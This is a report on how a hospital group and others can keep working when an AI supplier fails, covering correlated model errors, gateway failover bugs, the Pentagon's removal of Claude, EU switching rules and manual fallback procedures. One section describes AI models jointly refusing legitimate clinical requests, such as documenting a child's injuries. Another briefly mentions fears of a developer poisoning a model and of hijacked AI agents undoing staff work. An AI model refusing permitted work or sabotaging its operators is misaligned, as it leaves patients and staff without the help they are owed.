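Governments are a larger common cause of failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are all American, so a Canadian hospital that used any two of them could lose both to one order from Washington. Replacing one of them with a French or Japanese supplier could remove that weakness, provided that the new service did not run in American data centres. The hospital would then be exposed to two foreign governments, but each would have less power over it than Washington has now, because the hospital would lose its AI entirely only if both acted at once.

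### Shared mistakes in software

Software engineers have studied for decades whether separately built systems make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently, which copies of the same program do not. In 2023, for example, Britain's main and backup air-traffic control systems, which ran the same software, both stopped on the same flight plan.

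In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

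Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents (AI tools that write and run software), which between them used 23 models, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 115.

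Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would cover them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem.

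Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues took a vote among every possible group of three programs, 17,296 groups in total. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The averages exaggerate the benefit of voting, however, because one very bad program caused 56% of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the average for the groups.

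These numbers closely fit a simple explanation, that 18 of the 48 programs shared the same 419 failures. Any group of three that included at least two of the 18 would then vote for the wrong answer in all 419 cases. Such groups make up 31% of the possible groups, so the average across all groups would be 131 failures. The worst group did fail 419 times, compared with 10,469 failures for the worst single program. Voting protected users well against faults that only one program in the group had, but gave no protection when two had misunderstood the task in the same way.

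A hospital could cause its suppliers to share such mistakes by giving both the same unclear instructions. If its definition of "urgent" left out slow bleeding after a fall, two different models might both put a patient with this condition at the back of the queue. The hospital would need to correct the definition, since a third model given the same one could make the same mistake. A short trial would probably miss the problem, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

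Ron and colleagues studied faults in programs that were running. They did not test failures such as network outages, so their figures cannot be used to estimate β for two suppliers' downtime.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Language models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

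Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often on their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for a hospital, which will want two very accurate models. Buying from a different company also doesn't guarantee a different product. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the models.

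Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at forecasts instead of exam questions. He asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro concluded that a person learns only slightly more from consulting all three than from consulting one.

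Spiro's measure of error exaggerates the similarity. He subtracted the outcome from the forecast, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. Their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, although they disagree about every question. Some of the correlation Spiro found therefore comes from the shared outcomes, and we cannot tell from his figures how much comes from shared thinking. The study by Kim and colleagues is better evidence, because models that were both wrong could have picked different wrong answers but usually picked the same one.

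A customer would like to know in advance which pairs of models are most likely to err together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this for the 703 pairs among 38 models. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program, which shrinks files by finding repeated patterns, to estimate how much structure two models' answers shared. They then compared these estimates with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

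Pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common made fewer of the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce, after allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to give. The most similar fifth of pairs averaged 0.167, and the least similar fifth averaged 0.086, which is still more than chance would explain. The relationship held on all ten sets of questions but was weak, with a correlation of −0.216 after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. Comparing answers by meaning alone did not distinguish pairs that shared more mistakes from pairs that shared fewer. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar pairs makes a combined system more reliable, so a hospital could use their method to narrow its choice but should not rely on it.

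These findings matter less for a backup that only takes over during an outage, because it would make about as many mistakes as the original and nobody would be comparing the two. Shared mistakes do more damage when one system checks the other. Suppose each AI misses something important in 2% of scans. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same finding in 0.04% of scans, or two scans every five days at the hospital group. If half of each system's mistakes came from a common cause, the joint rate would be 1.01% by the formula above, or about ten scans a day.

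Shared mistakes also matter when the hospital leaves its main system because of a dangerous defect. If the radiologists discover that the system overlooks small bleeds in the brain, they need to know whether the second provider's system does too. The hospital should test the second system on the scans that the first got wrong, because the average accuracy in a sales brochure will not show whether both make the same mistakes.

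### Shared refusals

Most AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, and their rules overlap. For example, a model may decline to help with photographs of an injured child because its makers wanted to prevent abuse. In a hospital, those photographs may be evidence that a doctor needs to describe, and a second model whose makers had the same worry might also decline. Spiro suggests, as one possible explanation for his results, that training on human feedback may lead models from different companies towards the same idea of helpfulness, but he did not test this. None of the studies above was designed to measure refusals.

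A hospital can measure shared refusals fairly easily by collecting the cases that its main system declined over the past year and sending them to the candidate for second provider. If the main system declined 50 and the candidate declines 40 of those, β for refusals is about 80%, and the second provider would handle only ten of them. This is one of the few situations where an organisation can estimate β from its own records instead of guessing. The cases that both systems decline belong on the list of work that staff must always be able to do themselves.

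Companies may also withdraw the same ability at the same time. If researchers found a dangerous weakness in the way one company's models operate other software, its competitors might find the same weakness in their own models and responsibly switch off that function as well. The hospital would then lose both systems' ability to file reports on the same day.

### A model on one's own machines

Some developers publish their AI models' parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The hospital could run one of these models on its own computers as its second provider. No company could then close the hospital's account, raise its fee or retire the model. A foreign government could block new versions, but it would have no practical way to switch off the hospital's copy. The hospital could also keep using the model while cut off from the internet, as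 the Australian and American guidance on isolation would require.

Renting an openly released model from a cloud company gives part of this protection. Several companies may offer the same model, so the hospital can switch hosts without changing models, but it still depends on a host and on its own internet connection. The table compares four choices of second provider for a hospital outside the United States whose main supplier is American.

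| Second provider | Main supplier's data centre fails | Washington orders a stop | Hospital loses its internet link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company | Works if it uses other data centres | Stops if the order covers both | Stops |
| A company in another country | Works if it uses other data centres | Works if it does not depend on American ones | Stops |
| Openly released model in a rented cloud | Works if the cloud is a different one | Depends on the cloud company's country | Stops |
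| Openly released model on the hospital's machines | Works | The downloaded copy works | Works |

The local model still depends on the hospital's power, its sign-in service and the few people who know how to maintain it, and without a spare machine, a breakdown could take it offline for days. It may also share mistakes with the main system. The 349 models in Kim and colleagues' larger set, most of them openly released, agreed on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. A regulator may also have to approve a model before it can draft diagnoses, and general-purpose models usually don't have that approval.

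Memory is the main hardware requirement. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes about one byte, so a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 31 gigabytes and fits on a single powerful graphics card. Ron and colleagues used a model of that size from Google's Gemma family and a 397-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family. The larger model's parameters alone would almost fill five 80-gigabyte cards, leaving little memory for running it.

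Speed matters less to the hospital group. If each report required the model to produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments), 1,000 reports would take two million tokens, or about 70 a second over an eight-hour day. A single well-equipped server could probably manage that for a model of moderate size. A bank replacing an assistant used by 50,000 employees would need far more capacity.

The best openly released models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the agent that used Qwen and Gemma models, several of them openly released, produced an acceptable program in 10 of 18 attempts, while the other four agents together succeeded in 38 of 51. But the experiment tested only one programming task, and Google's Gemini, a closed model, did no better, with 8 successes in 15.

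A lag of some months is easier to accept than it sounds, because the backup is about as good as the system the hospital was content to use some months ago. It becomes a problem if the hospital has since rearranged its work around the newer model. Suppose the local model makes more mistakes, so that each radiologist can check only 80 of its reports a day instead of 100. The group would finish 800 scans a day and fall 200 behind. Its backlog would reach the limit of 3,000 on day 15, whereas without any AI it would pass the limit on day 4.

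Fifteen days would have covered every outage of 2026 described so far, but not three months of isolation. To stay within its limit for 90 days, the group could fall behind by no more than 33 scans a day, so each radiologist would have to check about 97 reports a day. Over so long a period, even a slightly worse model would put the hospital outside its tolerance. The group can measure how far behind the local model would put it by running the model on a few thousand old scans and timing how long its radiologists take to correct the reports. General test scores don't measure this.

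## Moving the work from one AI system to another

Once the hospital group has chosen a second provider, it has to be able to move its work there within its three-day limit. Replacing the model can be quick. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which runs intelligence software for the American military, said it was "simple to swap out the models". But the Pentagon then took more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, largely because of what staff and contractors had built around it.

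### What has to move besides the model

Prompts are the standing instructions that an organisation gives a model. A hospital's prompts might include several pages on which findings are urgent and how to word a report. Staff will have adjusted them over months to suit one model, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. The hospital therefore has to test its prompts on the second system and rewrite the parts that don't work.

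The new system also needs connections to the image archive and the patient records. The hospital has to create an account for it, decide what it may read and change, and cancel the old system's account after the move. If the old system was halfway through a long task or conversation, the replacement needs a record of what has happened so far.

Privacy officers, security staff and sometimes a medical regulator have to approve the second system before it can handle a patient's scan. The hospital can build the connections faster by paying for more programmers, but that won't speed up a regulator's approval.

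Staff habits may take longest to change. Radiologists who have checked one model's reports for a year know where it tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. She studies automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, and worried that this risk would be slightly higher early in a switch.

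### A failover, step by step

Many companies handle failover with a gateway, a program that sends their requests to one of several AI suppliers and tries another if one fails. In July 2026 Vishal Pandey and Gopal Singh of Metriqual, which runs its own gateway, published two studies of what can go wrong.

The organisation first has to notice that something has failed, which is harder if the system still appears to be working. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five gateway faults, two from the paper's own tests and three from public bug reports about LiteLLM, a popular gateway. In two of the five, the gateway reported success while it corrupted the work. One of these faults appeared when a model asked to open two files at once. The gateway gave both requests the same number, so the customer's software joined them into one meaningless instruction, and no error appeared until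 the next step. Five cases are too few to show how common such silent faults are, but they do show that a hospital should check the answers as well as the connection, for example by sending an old scan with a known result every ten minutes. About seven new scans would arrive between checks, so radiologists would have few reports to recheck if a test scan came back wrong.

Somebody then has to decide whether to switch or wait. The hospital group can manage for three days without AI and needs one day to move the work, so it can wait two days for the old system to recover. Claude's outage of 3 September lasted less than three hours. If the group switched at every interruption, the old system would often be back by the time staff finished the move. An emergency call centre cannot wait, so its software should switch within seconds, even though some switches will prove unnecessary.

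Redirecting the work can overwhelm the replacement. In one of Pandey and Singh's tests, 100 conversations switched at once to a free version of Google's Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. The software retried every two seconds, which could produce 3,000 requests a minute, and Gemini kept rejecting them. The standard remedy is to double the wait after each rejection and add a random delay, which spreads out the requests. But this adds no capacity, so 100 requests would still take nearly seven minutes at 15 a minute. Pandey and Singh used Claude as the backup for their published results.

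The replacement also needs a record of what has happened so far. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with 150 artificial conversations of seven to eleven messages. In each, the user mentioned a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, then discussed unrelated subjects and finally asked the assistant to recall the fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini handled the conversation until that last question, when the test software simulated a failure and sent the question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version of the gateway passed on the whole conversation, and the other only the last message.

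Pandey and Singh ran the test five times, for a total of 750 failovers per version. Claude recalled the fact in 744 of them when it had the whole conversation and in none when it had only the last message. In the six misses, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. Sending the whole conversation added 59 milliseconds on average, although some replies took many seconds longer. The five runs reused the same conversations, so the evidence amounts to 150 cases rather than 750.

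Pandey and Singh argue that common gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter lose the conversation because they treat each request separately. However, they did not test any of these gateways, and their own description of LiteLLM suggests that it would keep the conversation, since it forwards the identical request to the next supplier and in the usual format each request contains the whole conversation. The version that scored zero failed because Pandey and Singh had programmed it to discard everything but the last message.

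If a supplier stores the conversation on its own servers and the customer's software sends only the newest message, the gateway has no history to pass on when that supplier goes down. The customer can avoid this by keeping its own copy, but it must keep each conversation separate. In an early version of the test, the software kept all the conversations in one shared store. Nearly every failover succeeded with five conversations at a time. With 100, the success rate fell to about 28% because the backup model received pieces of other conversations. The gateway reported no errors. In a hospital, the same fault could put one patient's history into another patient's report.

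Radiologists next have to know whether the second system's reports are good enough to sign. The group can test the system on old scans whose findings it already knows. If the system missed 5% of brain bleeds, a test on 59 scans with bleeds would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss. If it missed 1%, the group would need 299 scans for the same chance. The group should run this test well before an emergency, because once the first system stops, all ten radiologists will be busy reading the 200 urgent scans by hand. On the day of the failover, they can rerun the second system on a few of the old scans to confirm that the prompts and connections still work.

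A gateway can also cause trouble when the group moves work back to the old system after it recovers. Many gateways count the requests in progress to keep each customer within its limit. The *Failure Atlas* describes a LiteLLM bug that left requests in the count after they had failed because of a supplier's error. After enough errors, the count reached the limit and the gateway refused all the customer's requests, although none were running. A hospital with this fault could find its main system still unavailable after the supplier had repaired it. Pandey and Singh simulated only one failure in each conversation, so their results do not show how well a conversation survives the move back. The hospital could return a tenth of its scans first, at a quiet hour, and compare the reports.

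### Running, ready or only under contract

How long a failover takes depends mainly on how much of this work the organisation has done beforehand. Engineers distinguish a backup that is already running from one that is prepared but idle. An organisation may also have only a signed contract. If choosing and buying a system took 20 of the 60 days that the unprepared hospital group needed, as assumed in the table, a contract would save it those 20 days.

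| State of the second provider | Time to switch | Scans left unread by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running: drafts 50 of the 1,000 reports every day | 1 hour | About 33 |
| Ready: connected, approved and tested, but idle | 1 day | 800 |
| Under contract only | 40 days | 32,000 |

The group can stay within its limit of 3,000 unread scans if the second system is running or ready. If it only has a contract with a second provider, it would exceed the limit on the fourth day, just as it would with no second provider.

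An idle system becomes less ready over time. Passwords expire, the hospital changes its archive, and the supplier may retire the version the group tested. The one-day estimate is therefore only as reliable as the latest test. A system that drafts 50 reports a day avoids most of these problems, because somebody notices at once when it stops working. Each radiologist also checks five of its reports a day and learns what mistakes it makes. But the supplier would have to increase its output twentyfold during a failover, so the contract has to reserve that capacity. Running a second system usually costs more each year than leaving it idle.

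### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the American Defense Department replaced Claude, an AI system it was using in a war. Claude had been the first AI model approved to run on the department's classified networks. Analysts used it to search and summarise intelligence, partly through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence and identifying targets.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to SecurityWeek, the company argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons.

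The Pentagon answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal. It also said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also worried that a developer could deliberately "poison the model" so that it failed the military. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a podcast he wanted several suppliers on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

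On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude in the war.

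| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month limit, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo gives the department 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 1 May | Eight companies have agreed to supply AI for classified networks |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
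| 10 September | Michael estimates that 90% of the move is complete |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Anthropic sued, calling the designation illegal retaliation. The Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one law on 27 August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The majority thought that Anthropic having trained the model and being able in theory to send updates was enough to uphold the designation. In November Anthropic was still contesting the ruling.

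Accounts differ about the last weeks of the move. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But a BBC report carried by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre cited several people who said the Pentagon had used Claude until the week before it declared the work over, including in operations against Iran. Various sources said Claude was part of Maven.

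Some of the disagreement may exist because units stopped using Claude at different speeds. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported in March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. The Pentagon may also have stopped using Claude less completely than it sounded. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost of an article about a television interview, quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work. His answer does not rule out other uses.

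### What took the time

The Pentagon needed 220 days from Hegseth's order to its announcement that use had ended. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that just starting the transition from the tools in use in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some of the new suppliers still had to prepare their systems for classified work.

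The order also had to pass through several levels of command. Breaking Defense obtained the memos and found, in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), that the Air Force took seven weeks to issue an order less than a page long. Contractors then had to find out where they used Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that a program it had bought from another firm relied on Claude.

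Replacing Claude in Maven meant rebuilding parts of the software, because developers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to create many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). The new systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters (in a report republished by Air Force Times) that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon said it had finished in just over seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have shortened the process. The published accounts don't include the number of systems that went through a full review.

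Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that staff and contractors thought it better than the alternatives, and that some expected the two sides to settle. A federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, betting on an agreement before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet, as OpenAI showed later that year when it reversed its decision to cut off Cursor. But expecting a reversal gives people a reason to put off preparing.

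Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own policy, and nobody has published a test comparing the work before and after the change. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which had no connection to the inbox and did not allow users to build agents. A good replacement model may therefore help little until staff have rebuilt its connections to other systems.

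The Pentagon chose to leave, and Claude kept running while it prepared. Amodei said Anthropic did not want to deprive soldiers of important tools during combat. The 220 days were therefore the length of an orderly departure. If the hospital group needed as long and its AI had stopped on the first day, it would have had a backlog of 176,000 scans. The Pentagon's contractors did not choose to leave, because their customer made the decision for them.

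A hospital could not persuade eight technology companies to compete for its work as the Pentagon did, but it might still move faster because it has fewer systems, fewer layers of command and no classified networks. Some useful preparations are fairly cheap. The hospital can keep a list of every program that uses the AI, store its prompts on its own computers and ask for approval of the second system early. Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. It said this before it had finished removing Claude, so the statement is evidence of its planning but not of how well the plan worked.

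### European rules on leaving a supplier

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for each outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. This would probably include an AI that screens a bank's payments for fraud. The firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan. Its contract must also include a transition period in which the old supplier continues the service.

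National supervisors check the firms, while European authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers they consider critical to finance. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI company. A bank that buys directly from a specialist AI company may therefore have a supplier that the European authorities do not oversee, although the bank's own supervisor can still examine its exit plan.

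Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers in every industry a right to switch between "data processing services", a term that covers cloud computing and probably most AI services rented over the internet. The supplier can require at most two months' notice and then has 30 days to complete the switch. If that is technically impossible, it must explain why and may take up to seven months. It has to keep the service running during the move, give reasonable help and hand over the customer's data. The customer can extend the transition once. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

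The standard three months would be enough for the unprepared hospital group, which needs 60 days, but the Pentagon would have needed an extension. The Data Act protects customers who decide to leave a supplier, but gives little help to those whose supplier has broken down or had to obey a foreign government. The Digital Operational Resilience Act does require financial firms to plan for a supplier's failure.

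The Data Act also leaves much of the work to the customer. A hospital could probably take its prompts and stored conversations, but it would have no right to a model the supplier had adjusted using the hospital's scans, because the Act protects suppliers' trade secrets. The hospital would still have to get the new system approved and retrain its staff.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

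A manager, auditor or supervisor can find out a good deal about a switching plan by asking for the record of its last test. Several signs suggest that the plan would fail:

- Nobody knows when the second system last handled real work or how long the move took.
- The plan names a supplier but not the person who may order the switch at three in the morning.
- The only current copy of the prompts is on the main supplier's servers.
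- The second supplier's contract allows fewer requests per minute than the organisation makes in its busiest hour.
- The timetable works only if the old system keeps running during the move.
- The second system is still waiting for a privacy, security or medical approval.
- The instructions end when the second system starts, with nothing about how to go back.

The hospital group could check most of these points by sending one ordinary day's scans to the second provider.

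## Doing the work by hand when no AI is available

If both of the hospital group's AI systems stop at once, its radiologists will have to read the scans themselves, so the group needs a manual fallback. British air traffic staff had to use theirs on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, when one fault stopped both their main computer system and its backup.

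### The British air traffic failure of 2023

Airlines file a plan for every flight, listing the points along its route. At Swanwick, in southern England, the air traffic company NATS runs a system that picks out the British part of each route and sends it to controllers. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure began at 08:32 with the plan for a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

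The software was searching for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It searched the airline's plan for DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France, and found it. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave Britain before it arrived, and the system stopped to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds.

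The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same hardware. It would have helped if a machine had broken, but for a software fault like this one, β (the share of failures that affect both systems) was 1.

Staff immediately began typing in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Swanwick had only seven manual terminals, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the system rejected. The control centre at Prestwick, in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff had no training in entering complete plans.

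| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop and manual entry begins |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour across Britain |
| 11:47 | An engineer able to do a full restart reaches Swanwick |
| 12:32 | The stored flight plans run out |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers speak to the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
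| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Nobody reported a safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. But the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, some of whom did not get home until the end of the week. The review's panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Writing the procedure

An organisation first has to settle its minimum service, the part of the work that has to continue. At Swanwick, staff used the terminals mainly to update the plans of aircraft already in the air and kept other aircraft on the ground. The hospital group has already set its minimum at 200 urgent scans a day, but if the AI has been deciding which scans are urgent, the hospital will lose that sorting along with the reports. The doctor who orders a scan could mark its urgency on the request instead, and should do so every day so that the marks already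 exist when the AI stops.

Somebody must have the authority to order the switch to manual work. The hospital could give it to the radiologist in charge of each shift, with a named deputy, and set a trigger such as 15 minutes without a report from the AI. Whoever gives the order doesn't need to know why the AI stopped or how long it will be down. Radiologists can start reading the urgent scans while managers decide whether to wait for the old system or move the work to the second provider.

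NATS had no single person in charge of the incident, and its engineers called for help one level at a time. Because of the holiday, the engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure, and by its own estimate the manufacturer then found the solution within 30 minutes. An organisation can shorten such delays by setting a time, perhaps half an hour, after which somebody phones the supplier even if its own engineers are still working on the problem.

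Staff also need the information that normally appears on their screens. The hospital could print a list of patients and requested scans every hour, and keep blank report forms, telephone numbers and the procedure on paper. Each form needs the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number. Numbering the forms lets staff tell when one is missing.

These records soon go out of date. Swanwick's controllers had four hours of stored flight plans, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. The hospital's morning list would leave out everyone who arrived in the afternoon.

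Finally, the procedure has to assign tasks. The example has so far assumed that a radiologist without AI reads 20 scans in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. That might be the pace when people improvise and each radiologist searches for images, types full reports and answers the telephone. With a prepared procedure, assistants would find the images, file the forms and take the calls, and the radiologist would write only the answer to the referring doctor's question. Suppose this cuts the time to 12 minutes a scan, so that each radiologist reads 40 a day.

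### The capacity and backlog calculation

Ten radiologists reading 40 scans a day can read 400, which covers all 200 urgent scans and 200 others. The remaining 600 join the backlog. The time before the backlog reaches its limit is:

days available = limit ÷ (scans arriving per day − scans read per day)

For the hospital group this is 3,000 ÷ (1,000 − 400), or five days.

| | Improvising | Prepared procedure |
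|---|---|---|
| Scans each radiologist reads per day | 20 | 40 |
| Scans the group reads per day | 200 | 400 |
| Scans added to the backlog per day | 800 | 600 |
| Time until the backlog reaches 3,000 | 3.75 days | 5 days |
| Scans read per day with two radiologists ill | 160 | 320 |

Doubling the reading speed gains the group only a day and a quarter, because most of the scans still go unread. The better reason to prepare is that, with two radiologists ill, the prepared group could still read all its urgent scans and have capacity for 120 more (last row).

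The department also needs a plan for clearing the backlog once the AI returns, because even with the AI the ten radiologists only keep pace with new scans. Two extra radiologists signing 100 reports a day each would need 15 days to clear a backlog of 3,000. A five-day stop would therefore disrupt the department for 20 days.

The backlog would take 15 days to clear in any order, but the order greatly affects how long some patients wait. If the radiologists read each day's new scans first and used only their spare capacity for old ones, some patients would wait more than two weeks. If they read urgent scans first and then the oldest of the others, nobody would wait more than about four days.

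Five days on paper would also leave 2,000 handwritten reports to copy into patients' records. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, or about six days for two clerks. Until they finish, a doctor looking at the computer might not know that a scan had found a tumour.

Restarting a failed system may not fix it. NATS engineers could not recover theirs by rebooting it, because the Paris plan remained at the front of the queue. Each time the connection came back, the system received the same plan and stopped again, until the manufacturer's engineers worked out that NATS had to move the plan aside. The hospital should likewise set aside the scans that its AI was processing when it failed, and check them before sending them to the second provider.

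NATS also stopped its conference calls with airlines and airports at about 15:00, three hours before the last restrictions ended. Aircraft and crews were still in the wrong places, and disruption at Bristol Airport lasted until 4 September. The hospital's procedure should stay in force until staff have cleared the backlog and copied the last paper report.

### Restoring power in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. The American government later blamed Russia. The hackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a programme on the security of industrial systems.

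The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with staff, reports that they erased files on control computers, disabled communication equipment at substations and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's telephone line for reporting power cuts.

The companies sent staff out to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. But two months later, CISA's investigators reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

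SANS praised the Ukrainian operators but warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks by hand. The Ukrainian staff had breakers they could operate manually, and they had to do so only once at each of a manageable number of sites. They did not have to match the speed of a computer all day, as radiologists or flight-plan clerks would. The outage was also small by national standards, as SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) points out, so it gives little evidence of how a whole country would cope with losing its control systems.

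The attack also exposed a danger that an ordinary outage does not, because the attackers used working control systems to open breakers. CISA therefore recommends that contingency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating control systems from other networks. An organisation that relied on AI agents would need to be able to cut them off in the same way if hackers took control of them or they began to do harm. Its staff could not safely work by hand while an agent was still undoing their changes.

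### Norsk Hydro's factories

Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium company, had to work by hand for much longer. On 19 March 2019 ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, spread through its offices and factories in 40 countries. The company refused to pay. Workers used pen and paper, and some retired employees came back to help run machines manually.

The results varied widely between parts of Norsk Hydro's business. The smelters kept running at almost normal levels with more manual work. A week after the attack, most of the division that shapes aluminium into parts was producing 70% to 80% of its usual volume, but its building-products unit was almost at a standstill. This is probably because smelters make a fairly standard product around the clock, while a factory making parts for windows and façades needs each customer's order and measurements, which were on the computers.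 The company estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner in the first half of 2019, roughly $65 million to $75 million.

A hospital radiology department resembles the building-products unit, because each scan is for a particular patient with their own history. Even skilled radiologists would get little done without a list of who was waiting and why.
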